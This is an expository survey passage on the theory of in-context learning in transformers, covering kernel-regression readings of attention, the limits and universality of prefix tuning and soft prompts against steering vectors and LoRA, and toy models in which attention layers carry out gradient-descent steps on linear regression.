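The value in each example's label slot starts as the label $y_i$ and, after layer $\ell$, is the remaining error $y_i - f_\ell(x_i)$. This is gradient descent on the squared error, where each step updates the whole function $f$ instead of a list of parameters. When the kernel is the plain dot product, it reduces to the ordinary gradient steps on the slope.

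Softmax divides each update by the total kernel weight at $x$. With $r = 1$, the first layer then computes the Nadaraya-Watson average, and the second adds a weighted average of the first layer's errors. In the two-example regression, the first layer predicts 5.19 and 5.64 at the known inputs, so the errors are $-2.19$ and $0.36$. Their weighted average at 3 is 0.24, which raises the prediction there from 5.86 to 6.09, above the limit of 6 that applies only to a single layer.

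Without the softmax division, many layers with a small enough step size lead to a function that passes through all the known answers, provided the kernel can fit them. Fitting this function is also called kernel regression, but it is a different method from softmax attention. As *Cubit* (2026) explains for the closely related kernel ridge regression, it requires solving a system of equations for all the examples together, while attention only normalizes the weights for each query. For the exponential kernel and the same two examples, this function is exact at 1 and 2 but predicts 0.39 at 3, where softmax attention predicts 5.86.

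Cheng and colleagues prove that the many-layer limit is the best possible predictor if the labels come from a Gaussian process (a random function whose values at similar inputs are correlated) with the same kernel. Labels on a straight line don't fit that assumption for the exponential kernel, so the prediction is poor.

In their experiments with small transformers trained on such data, the best attention function other than softmax was the one that matched the kernel used to generate the labels. Softmax did better than the matching exponential function with three layers and at least six examples, but worse with six examples and at least five layers. The trained weights had the predicted structure, which also transforms the inputs between layers. This is evidence that transformers can learn such an algorithm when trained on regression, but not that language models learn it by predicting text.

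### How fast the error falls

Nonparametric statistics also tells us how many examples a method needs. If a function has smoothness $\alpha$ and $d$ inputs, the lowest worst-case squared error that any method can guarantee from $n$ noisy examples shrinks like

$$n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$$

This is the minimax rate. When $\alpha = 1$, halving the error takes about 2.8 times as many examples with one input and 64 times as many with ten inputs.

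Kim, Nakamaki and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers are Minimax Optimal Nonparametric In-Context Learners*, prove that a simplified transformer can reach this rate up to a logarithmic factor. Their model is a deep network that turns each input into $N$ features, followed by one layer of linear attention. It trains on $T$ different regression tasks, and its error on a new task is at most a constant times

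$$N^{-2\alpha/d} + \frac{N\log N}{n} + \frac{N^2 \log N}{T}$$

The three terms come from using only $N$ features, having only $n$ examples in the prompt, and having seen only $T$ tasks in training. The best number of features is about $n^{d/(2\alpha+d)}$. Ignoring constants, this means 10 features and at least 10,000 training tasks for $\alpha = d = 1$ and 1,000 examples. With too few tasks, the last term dominates, and longer prompts no longer help.

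Despite the title, this theorem doesn't support the view of in-context learning as a softmax average. The model's prediction, before a final step that limits its range, is

$$\Big(\Gamma\,\frac1n\sum_i y_i\,\phi(x_i)\Big)\cdot\phi(x)$$

where $\phi(x)$ are the features and $\Gamma$ is a trained matrix. The bracket does not contain the query, so its $N$ numbers can replace the prompt, as the stored matrix does in other linear attention. In the example, 10 numbers replace 1,000 labeled inputs. So optimal nonparametric learning does not require keeping every example, although the summary has to grow with the number of examples to keep the optimal rate.

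The proof assumes that training finds the weights with the lowest training error. Kim and colleagues also find that the method falls short of the minimax rate for functions whose smoothness varies strongly from place to place. The best features differ from one such function to another, but a model with frozen weights can't adapt its features to the prompt.

In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai (2026) take a single softmax head with random, untrained weights and construct a soft prompt, a list of freely chosen vectors, that makes the head approximate a given function. Each prompt vector represents one known input and answer. Hsu and Lai solve linear equations to make each vector's score match the exponent of a Gaussian kernel, which also removes the bias towards long keys. They then raise the scores of all prompt vectors so that the query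 token hardly attends to itself, which in the terms used here pushes the gate towards 1. The error falls at the minimax rate up to logarithmic factors when $\alpha \le 1$, but the prompt vectors must get longer as their number grows. The construction does not show that ordinary words could have the same effect.

The soft prompt stays the same for every query, but its effect on the output can be almost any smooth function of the query. A single added vector would shift the output by the same amount for every query.

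### Kernel regression in a language model

*Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to models trained on ordinary text. Its theorem assumes that the training text comes from a hidden Markov model, which jumps at random between hidden states and emits a word at each. Every task has its own starting state, and a separator between examples returns the process to a starting state. The theorem also assumes that the tasks produce sufficiently different text and that the examples in the prompt are independent samples from one task.

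Under these assumptions, an ideal Bayesian predictor that uses the true process gives nearly the same label probabilities as a Nadaraya-Watson average over the examples' labels. The kernel compares two inputs by how each changes the probabilities of the hidden states. The gap between the two predictions is at most the sum of two terms. The first shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of examples. The second reflects how much the task differs from the training text as a whole and does not depend on $n$, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the predictions converge as the prompt gets longer.

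The theorem is about an ideal predictor, not a transformer. Han and colleagues call the link to attention a loose analogy, because their kernel is a dot product without an exponential. Without the exponential, if the number of hidden states is finite, one fixed matrix and one fixed vector can replace the prompt exactly in the theorem's predictor, as they can in linear attention with a denominator.

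Han and colleagues experimented on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers of 16 heads, mainly using the task of classifying movie reviews as positive or negative. Attention concentrated on the start of the prompt, the end of the test review, and the examples' label tokens. They then tried to reconstruct the model's answer from one head at a time. They weighted each example's label by the head's highest attention to that example and chose the label with the largest total. The best head matched the model's answer 89.2% of the time and the correct answer 86.4% of the time. Across six classification tasks, the best head for each task had a reported accuracy of between 63% and 86%.

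In the heads that reconstructed answers well, attention tended to be higher for examples that, read alone, led the model to next-word predictions similar to those for the query, though the correlations were not high. Linear regressions could recover an example's label from the value vectors near its label token, and the model's prediction for that example from the key vectors. So in this setting some value vectors carry labels, as the kernel reading requires.

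This evidence suggests a shared mechanism, but it is limited. The best head was selected from 448, and guessing gets about half of the answers right on a balanced two-way task. Han and colleagues did not alter the attention weights to see whether the answers changed, so the head may reflect a prediction that the model computes elsewhere. They also list two findings that the theory doesn't explain. Reordering the examples can change a model's answers, although a weighted average ignores order, and models often perform well with random labels, although an average of random labels contains no information about the task.

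### What the kernel reading implies for steering

In statistical terms, the context shift of a single head, $\lambda\,(o_P - o_X)$, moves the output from the input's prediction, $o_X$, towards the context's prediction, $o_P$. The gate $\lambda$ is large when most of the keys similar to the query are in the context.

Both predictions and the gate depend on the query, so computing the shift for a new query requires the stored keys and values, or a summary that approximates them. A constant steering vector is exact for the head only if the shift is the same for every query that occurs.

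A very wide kernel comes close to this. If we divide all scores in the regression example by 100, the average is 4.51 for query 1 and 4.52 for query 3. Both examples get almost the same weight whatever the query, so the output stays close to the mean of the labels. A shift can also be nearly constant if the context's values are all alike and the gate and the input's own contribution hardly vary. An instruction that applies equally to every word might meet these conditions better than a set of labeled examples, where different queries need different labels, but this would have to be measured.

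If the shift varies across queries, the constant that approximates it with the least squared error over a set of queries is its average. Adding a fixed matrix lets the correction vary linearly with the token's vector, much as local linear attention improves on a local constant fit. A thought patch has this form, but it approximates changes to the MLP instead of a head's output.

Steering a whole model can work even when one head's shifts are not flat, because later layers can make the effect of a constant vector vary with the input. Suppose an MLP unit replaces negative numbers with zero, and steering adds 2 to its input. An input of 1 becomes 3, so the unit's output rises by 2, but an input of $-3$ becomes $-1$, so the output stays at zero. A constant vector that fits a head's shifts badly may therefore still lead the model to the right answers.

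## Proofs of what prefixes, vectors and weight changes can reach

If only one query token matters, almost any intervention can produce almost any output. A steering vector can add the difference between the current output and the target. A prefix with a freely chosen key and value can also reach any target $t$, because at gate $\lambda$ the value $o_X + (t - o_X)/\lambda$ moves a head's output from $o_X$ to $t$. The methods differ when a single vector, prefix or weight change has to work for many inputs.

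Suppose two inputs end in the same token, so that token has the same query vector in the first layer for both. One head outputs $(1,0)$ at that token for one input and $(0,1)$ for the other, and the task is to swap the two outputs.

A constant vector can't do this, because it would have to be $(-1,1)$ in one case and $(1,-1)$ in the other. A prefix can't do it either. It moves the output part of the way towards $o_P$, which depends only on the prefix and the query, so both outputs move towards the same point. To bring $(1,0)$ as far as $(0,1)$, that point has to lie beyond $(0,1)$ on the line through both. To bring $(0,1)$ as far as $(1,0)$, it has to lie beyond $(1,0)$, at the opposite end. But a rank-one weight change is enough. If the next weight matrix is the identity, then

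$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the new matrix swaps the outputs.

*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) proves a general limit on soft prompts, which are vectors used in place of word embeddings at the lowest layer. For a one-layer transformer, the paper constructs a dataset of two training examples that no soft prompt of any length can fit exactly. The examples end in the same token but require different outputs there. The proof assumes that the query, key and value matrices have full rank and that the MLP is invertible or close to it. In tests on three such datasets, lengthening the prompt beyond a certain point did not reduce the error further, while a rank-2 LoRA update to the MLP brought the error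 below $10^{-10}$.

### What a prefix leaves unchanged

Within one layer, the limit follows from the split of the softmax. Without a prefix, input token $j$ gets the attention weight $\alpha_j = e^{s_j}/Z_X$. The prefix adds its mass to the denominator and leaves the numerator alone:

$$\alpha'_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{Z_P + Z_X} = \frac{Z_X}{Z_P+Z_X}\cdot\frac{e^{s_j}}{Z_X} = (1-\lambda)\,\alpha_j$$

A prefix scales a head's attention weights on all input tokens by the same factor, so the ratio between any two of them stays the same. If a head puts 0.9 of its attention on the smallest number in a list and 0.1 on the largest, a prefix that takes half of the head's attention changes these to 0.45 and 0.05. No prefix can make the head attend more to the largest number than to the smallest. Fine-tuning can, because it changes the matrices that compute the attention scores.

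Petrov and colleagues (2023) conclude that a prefix can only add a bias, $\lambda\,o_P$, to a layer's output. The bias has a fixed direction for a single prefix vector, and can vary within the span of the value vectors for a longer prefix. In the trained prefixes they examined, the direction hardly varied, because attention was divided among the prefix positions in nearly the same way for every input. They suspect that this is because each vector has to both attract attention and set the direction of the bias. If so, the term that a trained prefix adds to a layer resembles a steering vector with a fixed direction and a variable strength.

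To find out which tasks prefixes can teach, Petrov and colleagues trained small transformers on simple operations with lists of digits:

| Model | Trained on | New target | Prefix tuning | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 1 head | sorting in ascending order | sorting in descending order | 0% | full fine-tuning: 85% |
| 1 layer, 4 heads | ascending, descending, adding 1, adding 2 | any one of the four | 90–98% | before tuning: 22–25% |
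| 40 layers, 4 heads | the same four | ascending, then adding 1 | 93% | before tuning: 0% |
| 40 layers, 4 heads | the same four | replacing each digit by its number of occurrences | 1% | before tuning: 0% |
| 4 layers, 4 heads | the same four | replacing each digit by its number of occurrences | 0% | rank-one LoRA: 92% |

Without a prefix, the input to the model trained on four tasks didn't indicate which one to perform, so the model performed one at random. A tuned prefix specified the task. The attention outputs at the last input position showed no relation to the performed task before tuning, but they formed a separate cluster for each prefix afterwards. Petrov and colleagues infer that the heads solve all four tasks in parallel and that the bias leads the MLP to select one of the solutions. Prefix tuning could also combine two operations the model had already learned. It couldn't teach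 the model to count occurrences, even though two layers with two heads are enough for that task.

The last row of the table compares a prefix of 12 vectors with a LoRA update that has the same number of trained parameters. The fixed attention ratios can't fully explain the difference, because Petrov and colleagues applied LoRA only to the MLPs, which also left every query and key matrix unchanged. Both methods could affect attention only by altering the hidden states passed to later layers. A more likely reason is that a weight change multiplies each token's vector, while a prefix interacts with it only through attention scores.

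### Two layers and more

A prefix can change the attention ratios of the next layer. Petrov and colleagues derive the formula for two attention layers with nothing between them. Write $t_i$ for the lower layer's output at token $i$ without the prefix, $v$ for the value of a one-vector prefix and $H$ for $W_Q^\top W_K$ in the upper layer. If the gate is $\lambda$ at every token, the new score between query token $i$ and token $j$ is

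$$(1-\lambda)^2\, t_i^\top H\, t_j \;+\; \lambda(1-\lambda)\, v^\top H\, t_j \;+\; \text{terms that are the same for every } j$$

The last terms cancel in the softmax. The middle term raises or lowers the attention to token $j$ according to that token's content, but by the same amount for every query token. The first term alone matches queries with keys, and the prefix can only shrink it. Fine-tuning can change $H$ and so create new matches.

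This formula leaves out MLPs and all later layers, where the effects become more complicated. Haonan Wang and colleagues, who developed PrefixMemory-Tuning, found that prefixes changed the attention patterns of large language models considerably, and that longer prefixes changed them more. They therefore reject the explanation that prefix tuning does poorly on these models because attention patterns stay fixed. Their finding is consistent with the proof for one layer, but it shows that we can infer little about a deep model from that proof alone.

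Yihan Wang and colleagues also prove a limit for transformers with any number of layers. If every attention block and every MLP brings any two inputs closer together before the residual connection adds the original back, the whole transformer is invertible. Two different inputs then can't have the same output, so no prompt can fit a dataset that assigns the same output to both. The condition on attention holds only for prompt vectors of limited norm, so the limit may not apply to prompts with larger vectors. When Wang and colleagues tuned soft prompts on LLaMA-7B, the norm of the prompt matrix grew until the loss leveled off.

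### Prompts that approximate any function

Other theorems seem to prove the opposite. Yihan Wang and colleagues show, in the same paper, that soft prompts can make a suitable transformer approximate any function from sequences to sequences, as long as the function's slope stays below a given limit. Their proof rounds all inputs and outputs to a grid, which leaves a finite number of functions. It then builds a transformer that contains all of them, and the prompt selects which one to apply. For one input number and one output number, each rounded to one of ten values, there are $10^{10}$ functions. Ten prompt vectors with ten possible settings each are enough to give every function its own prompt. The transformer acts as a lookup table, and a finer grid requires more layers.

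*Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) does not use the table. It uses a single attention head whose weights do not depend on the target function, and inputs that lie on a sphere. As in Hsu and Lai's construction, each prefix vector stores a point and the function's value there, and the head computes a kernel average of these values with the gate pushed to 1. Adding prefix vectors reduces the error without changing the weights.

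The prefix may have to be extremely long. For inputs on an $m$-dimensional sphere, with $m \ge 8$, the proof guarantees an error of $\epsilon$ with a number of vectors that grows like

$$\epsilon^{-(10 + 14m + 4m^2)}$$

At $m = 8$ the exponent is 378, so halving the error multiplies the guaranteed length by about $10^{114}$. Training the weights instead usually gives growth of $\epsilon^{-m}$, a factor of 256. The bound may be far from tight, and whether prefixes inherently need more parameters remains open. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) calculates that an earlier construction would need a prompt longer than $10^{10^{640}}$ to store two input–output pairs of size 2.

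For sequences of $T$ tokens, Petrov and colleagues' construction needs $T+2$ attention layers with one head each. Two layers compress the whole sequence into a single number, and each of the other $T$ layers computes the output for one position. The number of layers does not depend on the error.

In *In-Context Algorithm Emulation in Fixed-Weight Transformers*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that two softmax attention layers with fixed weights and no MLP can imitate any algorithm that a single attention head can carry out, such as linear regression, ridge regression (which also penalizes large weights) or one step of gradient descent. The input must contain the target head's query, key and value matrices. The first layer uses these to compute the queries, keys and values that the target head would have computed, and the second layer performs the attention. Replacing the matrices in the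 input switches the algorithm.

However, the theorem in Hu and colleagues' 2025 preprint puts the program's matrices in the vector of every input token, not in a prefix. For a target head with 64-by-64 matrices, this adds 24,576 entries to each token's vector. The common factor $1-\lambda$ places no limit on such an input, because the tokens' own queries and keys now contain the program. Training only partly confirmed the precision stated in the theorem, with the mean squared error falling from 3.47 to 0.69 as the number of heads in the first layer rose from 1 to 12.

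Several related theorems also choose the fixed weights to suit the task. According to *Ask, and it shall be given*, one transformer of finite size can compute any computable function, given the right prompt. *In-Context Universal Approximation, Compositional Generalization, and Algorithm Emulation* proves that prompts for simple subprograms can make a fixed transformer run them in combination. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) shows that giving the first MLP a special activation function greatly reduces the number of prompt tokens its proof requires.

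### Why the theorems are compatible

| Result | Weights | Depth | Prompt or prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov and colleagues, 2023: attention ratios stay fixed | any | one layer | any length |
| Yihan Wang and colleagues: two examples that no prompt fits | full-rank attention matrices, nearly invertible MLP | one layer | any length |
| Yihan Wang and colleagues: all functions of limited slope | built for the desired error | grows as the error shrinks | long enough to number all the functions |
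| Petrov and colleagues, 2024: all continuous functions | built, the same for every target function | one layer for single tokens, $T+2$ for sequences | grows as the error shrinks |
| Hu and colleagues: any algorithm that one head can run | built | two attention layers | target matrices inside every token |

The limits apply to weights that someone else has already chosen. In the universality theorems, the weights are chosen as part of the proof, so they can include whatever the prompt could not add. In the 2024 construction, the attention ratios among input tokens never have to change, because the head that looks up stored values ignores the other input tokens and the layers that combine tokens do so in a way that is fixed in advance.

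Depth also removes the obstacle in the swap example. There, the two inputs had the same last token, and therefore the same query and the same $o_P$. After one layer has mixed the tokens, the last token's hidden state contains information about the rest of the input, so the next layer's queries can differ, and so can $o_P$.

No similar guarantee exists for arbitrary weights. In 2023, Petrov and colleagues gave a simple counterexample in which all information has to pass through an MLP with a zero weight matrix, so no prefix can restore it. But the weights don't always need careful design. Hsu and Lai's proof works for random weights, with a trade-off between the length of the prompt vectors, their number and the hidden dimension.

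Petrov and colleagues think pretraining is highly unlikely to produce their construction for sequences. They suggest that real prompts change how a model processes single tokens, much as fine-tuning the MLPs would, and rely on existing attention patterns to combine tokens. This would fit the experiments with digits. Which functions a prefix can produce in a given pretrained model remains an open problem.

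The two papers also draw opposite conclusions about safety. In 2023, Petrov and colleagues argued that prompts cannot give a model new harmful skills, so a successful prompt attack must expose skills that safety training had only hidden. In 2024, they asked whether anyone could prevent a transformer from showing undesirable behavior under some prompt. Neither conclusion is secure, because the first rests mainly on toy models and the second on hand-built weights, as Petrov and colleagues caution.

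### Comparing the interventions

Within one layer, we can settle most of the comparisons between interventions:

| To match exactly | Use only | Always possible? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| a prompt of real words | a soft prompt | yes | it can copy the word embeddings |
| a soft prompt | a prefix at every layer | yes | it can copy the keys and values that the model computes |
| a prefix | a constant vector | no | a prefix's shift varies with the query |
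| a constant vector | a prefix | no | a prefix shrinks differences between inputs |
| a rank-one change to the MLP | a prefix | no | a prefix cannot swap two outputs |
| a prefix | changes to the attention matrices | no | a prefix has an effect even on zero inputs |

The first two relations also hold for whole models, and neither holds in reverse. A model with a vocabulary of $V$ words has only $V$ one-word prompts, while a soft prompt of one vector can take infinitely many values. Petrov and colleagues built a transformer in which one such vector can specify any mapping from an input word to an output word. With ten words, that is $10^{10}$ mappings, compared with at most ten for a one-word prompt. In LLaMA-7B, the 32,000 one-token prompts led to 24,426 different completions, and an incomplete search over a single soft-prompt vector found 46,812. *Prefix-Tuning* reports the same order in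 practice, with vectors trained only at the lowest layer working significantly worse than vectors trained at every layer.

What the model learned in training also limits what a prompt of real words can do. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, treat a prompt as evidence that an ideal Bayesian predictor takes into account. Suppose such a predictor has learned only about coins that land heads 30% or 70% of the time. No sequence of flips can make it predict heads with a probability outside that range, such as 90%, but a change to its weights could. Real networks only approximate such a predictor, so this example suggests a similar limit for language models but doesn't prove one.

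A prefix can't exactly match a constant vector because its gate $\lambda$ can't be zero. If two inputs end in the same token and have the same attention mass, the prefix multiplies the difference between their outputs by $1-\lambda$, while a constant vector leaves the difference unchanged. A prefix with a small gate and a long value vector can come close. With a gate of 0.01 and the value $(100,100)$, it changes the outputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ to $(1.99,1)$ and $(1,1.99)$. Adding the constant vector $(1,1)$ would give $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$.

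The 2023 paper calls prefix tuning "strictly less expressive than full fine-tuning", which means that fine-tuning can do everything a prefix can, and more. The swap example and the experiments support the claim that weight changes can do things a prefix can't. But in a single attention layer without biases, weight changes can't do everything a prefix can. When the inputs are zero, a prefix still affects the output, but changing the attention matrices doesn't. Chen and colleagues made the same argument for linear attention. In a full model, biases and MLPs might make up for this limitation.

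A change to a weight matrix can't always match the effect of adding a constant vector, because it has no effect on a zero input. It can if all inputs have the same nonzero component along some direction. Inputs usually meet this condition if they come from a normalization that subtracts the mean and adds a learned offset, because dividing each entry by its learned scale and adding the results gives the same sum for every token. A rank-one change that computes this sum can then add the same vector for every token.

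LoRA with matrices of rank $r$ can sometimes produce a change of higher rank. Some versions start from a nonzero low-rank matrix and subtract it from the frozen weights, so that training begins at the original model. The total change is the difference of two rank-$r$ matrices. Li and colleagues prove that its rank cannot exceed $2r$, whatever the starting point. Merging the update into the weights and starting again raises the limit by $r$ each time.

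Comparing parameter counts is less conclusive. For one layer with hidden states of $d$ numbers, Yihan Wang and colleagues construct $n$ examples (with $n$ less than $d$) that take at least $n$ prompt vectors to fit, or $nd$ parameters. They also show that a low-rank (LoRA) update to the MLP can fit $n$ examples with on the order of $nd$ parameters. Both bounds scale with $nd$, so they don't prove that LoRA needs fewer parameters than prompt tuning.

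### Hidden states that no prompt produces

Steering can produce hidden states that no prompt can. In a model that normalizes before each component, every attention block and MLP receives vectors of limited length, so the length of its output is limited too. The hidden state is the sum of the token's embedding and these outputs, so no prompt can push its length at a given layer past a fixed maximum, but a strong enough steering vector can. The same maximum applies to soft prompts, though not to prefixes with freely trained value vectors.

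A counting argument gives a similar answer for weaker steering. We can number all finite texts 1, 2, 3 and so on, but the possible steering vectors form a continuum. In exact arithmetic, most steering vectors therefore lead to a state that no text produces exactly. On a computer, a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers has $2^{65{,}536}$ possible settings. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are too few prompts shorter than about 4,400 tokens to produce them all.

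However, an exact match is a very strict standard. A steered state close to a prompted one would probably have much the same effect on the next word, and even two distant states can lead to the same word. We can't conclude from these arguments whether the vectors people use in practice, at moderate strengths, lead to states near those that some prompt produces. Finding such a prompt would settle an individual case, but a failed search would not prove that none exists.

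## Toy models: when the implied update is a gradient step

The theorems about prompts and prefixes mostly concern weights chosen for the proof. To see what training produces, several groups have trained small transformers on a single task, in-context linear regression. Each prompt contains inputs $x_i$ with labels $y_i = w\cdot x_i$, and the model must predict the label of a new input. The vector $w$ changes from prompt to prompt, so the model must infer $w$ from the examples. Researchers can use this setting to test the claim that a model learns in context by the same procedure as gradient descent on a task loss.

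### Weights that take one gradient step

In the dual form, a gradient step looks like linear attention with error signals as values. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, found weights for which a linear attention layer computes these error signals itself. Each token holds a whole example, with the input $x_i$ stacked on top of its label $y_i$. The query token holds the new input and a zero. For a linear model that starts from zero, the weights are

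$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & -I \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_O = \frac{\eta}{N}\, I$$

where $N$ is the number of examples. Keys and queries keep only the input, and values keep only the label, with its sign reversed. In a token with input $x$, the layer therefore changes the label slot by

$$-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i^\top x) = -\Delta W\,x$$

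where $\Delta W$ is one gradient step of size $\eta$ on half the mean squared error.

With $\eta/N = 0.1$ and the earlier examples, 1 with label 3 and 2 with label 6, the first layer changes the two label slots from 3 and 6 to 1.5 and 3. It changes the label slot of the query token, whose input is 3, from 0 to $-4.5$. Reversing the sign gives 4.5, the prediction after one gradient step. The example tokens now hold the remaining errors, so a second layer with the same weights takes a second step and predicts 6.75. These predictions match gradient descent on the squared error, not the inner-product loss. For this to work, the layers must leave the query token out of the keys and values, since its label slot is no longer zero after the first layer.

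As in other linear attention layers, a single weight change, here 1.5, can replace the examples for every query. A constant vector cannot, because the required shift, $1.5x$, depends on the input $x$. If inputs are spread evenly around zero, these shifts average to zero, so the best constant steering vector is zero.

### What trained attention layers learned

Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a single linear attention layer on such paired tokens, starting from small random weights. In most experiments, each prompt had ten noise-free examples, and the ten-dimensional inputs came from a uniform distribution between $-1$ and 1. Every training step used new tasks. They compared the trained layer with one step of gradient descent, using the step size that worked best across 10,000 tasks.

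They compared the two on another 10,000 tasks, measuring the distance between the predictions, and the angle and distance between the weight vectors that each method implied (the derivative of its prediction with respect to the new input). The losses were identical and the weight vectors were almost perfectly aligned.

Von Oswald and colleagues point out that different algorithms could still produce such similar results, so they ran three more tests:

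- After they corrected for one arbitrary scale factor, the trained matrices matched the constructed ones. Averaging the two sets of weights gave the same loss.
- When they made the inputs or the true weights larger than in training, both methods got worse in the same way.
- When they applied the same layer 50 times and multiplied each update by 0.75, the loss fell exactly as it did for gradient descent. Without this damping, both methods quickly diverged.

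The match in weights is the strongest evidence because it concerns the computation, not just its results. But a single linear attention layer could have learned few alternatives to a gradient step. Apart from some terms that are zero in the construction, its prediction must have the form $\sum_i y_i\,x_i^\top A\,x$, where $A$ is a trained matrix. If no input direction is special, $A$ is almost bound to be a multiple of the identity, which makes the prediction a gradient step.

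Deeper models had more freedom and used it. Linear attention models with two or five layers did better than the same number of gradient steps. Their predictions matched a variant that von Oswald and colleagues call GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step:

$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma XX^\top)\,x_j$$

The columns of $X$ are the inputs. Suppose $XX^\top$ is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, and $\gamma = 0.1$. The transformation multiplies the first coordinate by 0.6 and the second by 0.9, so the diagonal entries become 1.44 and 0.81. Their ratio falls from 4 to about 1.8, and gradient descent converges faster when this ratio is close to 1. For the five-layer model, each step of GD++ needed its own step size and $\gamma$, ten tuned numbers in all. The simple scale correction no longer kept the loss from rising when the weights were averaged, so the evidence for the deeper model rests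 more on its outputs.

### Softmax, separate tokens and curved functions

A single softmax head could not match a gradient step. For small scores, $e^{s}$ is about $1+s$, so every example gets a positive weight even if its score is negative. Subtracting a second head with negated scores can cancel this offset, because $(1+s) - (1-s) = 2s$. Two-headed layers learned roughly this cancellation and did much better than one head, though they still had trouble reaching the loss of gradient descent. Layer normalization also worsened performance and the match to gradient descent.

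In ordinary text, an input and its label are separate tokens. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer model on prompts in that format, and its loss matched that of one gradient step, not two. Shortly before the loss dropped, the first layer's output at each token started to depend strongly on the neighboring token. The first layer apparently copied labels next to their inputs, and the second took the gradient step. Training with this format took about ten times as long and succeeded only with softmax in the first layer. Softmax made the gradient step less exact but helped put the examples in the right format.

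Another experiment used a nonlinear task, predicting points on sine waves of varying height and phase from ten examples. The model had an MLP followed by one linear attention layer. Its predictions closely resembled those of an MLP trained so that one gradient step on its last layer would fit a new wave. The model's MLP had learned features that made the problem linear.

### Which algorithm deeper softmax models follow

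Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, trained models closer to ordinary transformers, with softmax attention, MLPs and separate tokens for inputs and labels. The inputs and true weights came from Gaussian distributions, and each prompt had 40 examples. The algorithm that best described a model's predictions on noiseless data depended on its depth. The last column shows what each algorithm would predict for the input 3 in the two-example problem:

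| Layers | Closest algorithm | Prediction at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | one gradient step (size 0.1) | 4.5 |
| 2–4 | ridge regression (penalty 1) | 7.5 |
| 8 or more | least squares | 9 |

The one-layer models were closest to a gradient step, but even their fit was poor. This may be partly because a single layer has no earlier layer to combine inputs with their labels.

The main model had 16 layers and eight-dimensional inputs. The squared difference between its predictions and those of least squares, adjusted for dimension, was below 0.01 for almost any number of examples. With fewer than eight examples, many weight vectors fit the data perfectly, and the model's predictions matched those of the shortest one, which least squares also chooses by convention. When Akyürek and colleagues added noise to the labels, the model behaved like ridge regression with the optimal penalty for that amount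 of noise.

These results show which solution a model reaches, but not how it gets there. It could reach the least-squares solution by taking many gradient steps or by solving the equations directly. Akyürek and colleagues proved that transformers can carry out steps of either method, but the proof does not show which one a trained model uses. They also trained small networks, called probes, to read intermediate quantities from the hidden states of a model for four-dimensional problems. The probes could first read the sum $\sum_i y_i x_i$ around layer 7 and the least-squares weights around layer 12. That order is consistent with both methods, and probes can't show whether the model uses the quantities they read.

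### What training provably converges to

*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that, for one layer of linear attention, a construction essentially the same as von Oswald's minimizes the training loss for linear regression. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) prove in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* that when the inputs are Gaussian and their variance differs between directions, the best such layer takes a preconditioned step, which multiplies the gradient by a matrix before using it.

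Both results describe the minimum without proving that training reaches it. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, prove this second part, for gradient descent with infinitely small steps, an unlimited supply of prompts and a particular kind of initialization. The tokens are again pairs, and the inputs are Gaussian with covariance matrix $\Lambda$. After training on prompts with $N$ examples, the layer's prediction from $M$ examples is

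$$\hat y = x^\top\,\Gamma^{-1}\Big(\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M y_i x_i\Big), \qquad \Gamma = \Big(1+\frac1N\Big)\Lambda + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)}{N}\,I$$

The bracket is the gradient step from zero, and $\Gamma^{-1}$ is the preconditioner. Suppose the two input directions have variances of 4 and 1, the true weights are $(1,1)$, and the test prompt is very long. The bracket is then close to $(4,1)$, so a plain step of size 1 overestimates the first weight fourfold. With training prompts of length $N = 20$, $\Gamma$ has entries 4.45 and 1.30, and the preconditioned step gives $(0.90, 0.77)$. Only longer training prompts can bring the result closer to $(1,1)$. In general, the excess error shrinks like $1/M + 1/N^2$.

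Training stores $\Gamma$ in the weights, and the layer does not recompute it from the prompt, so it is correct only for inputs distributed as in training. If all the inputs in a test prompt are twice as large, the bracket is four times as large, and so is the ratio of the predictions to the right answers. Least squares would be unaffected. Training on varied inputs does not solve the problem for a single layer. When Zhang and colleagues let the variance in each direction change from prompt to prompt, following an exponential distribution, the average prediction converged to one third of the right answer even with unlimited examples.

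They also trained GPT-2-style models on 20-dimensional problems. These performed better on changed inputs, especially after training on varied ones, but were still worse than least squares when the variance was nine times its training value. A pretrained model could therefore behave like least squares on familiar inputs but not on unfamiliar ones.

For several layers, Ahn and colleagues prove only that, within restricted families of weights, the training loss is essentially flat at settings that perform preconditioned gradient descent or a generalization of GD++. The proof doesn't rule out other such points or show that these give the lowest loss. In experiments with three linear layers and five-dimensional inputs, training approached these settings, and the loss fell almost to zero. They also found a similar optimum for one layer of attention with ReLU instead of softmax, for Gaussian inputs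 with equal variance in all directions and a further restriction on the weights.

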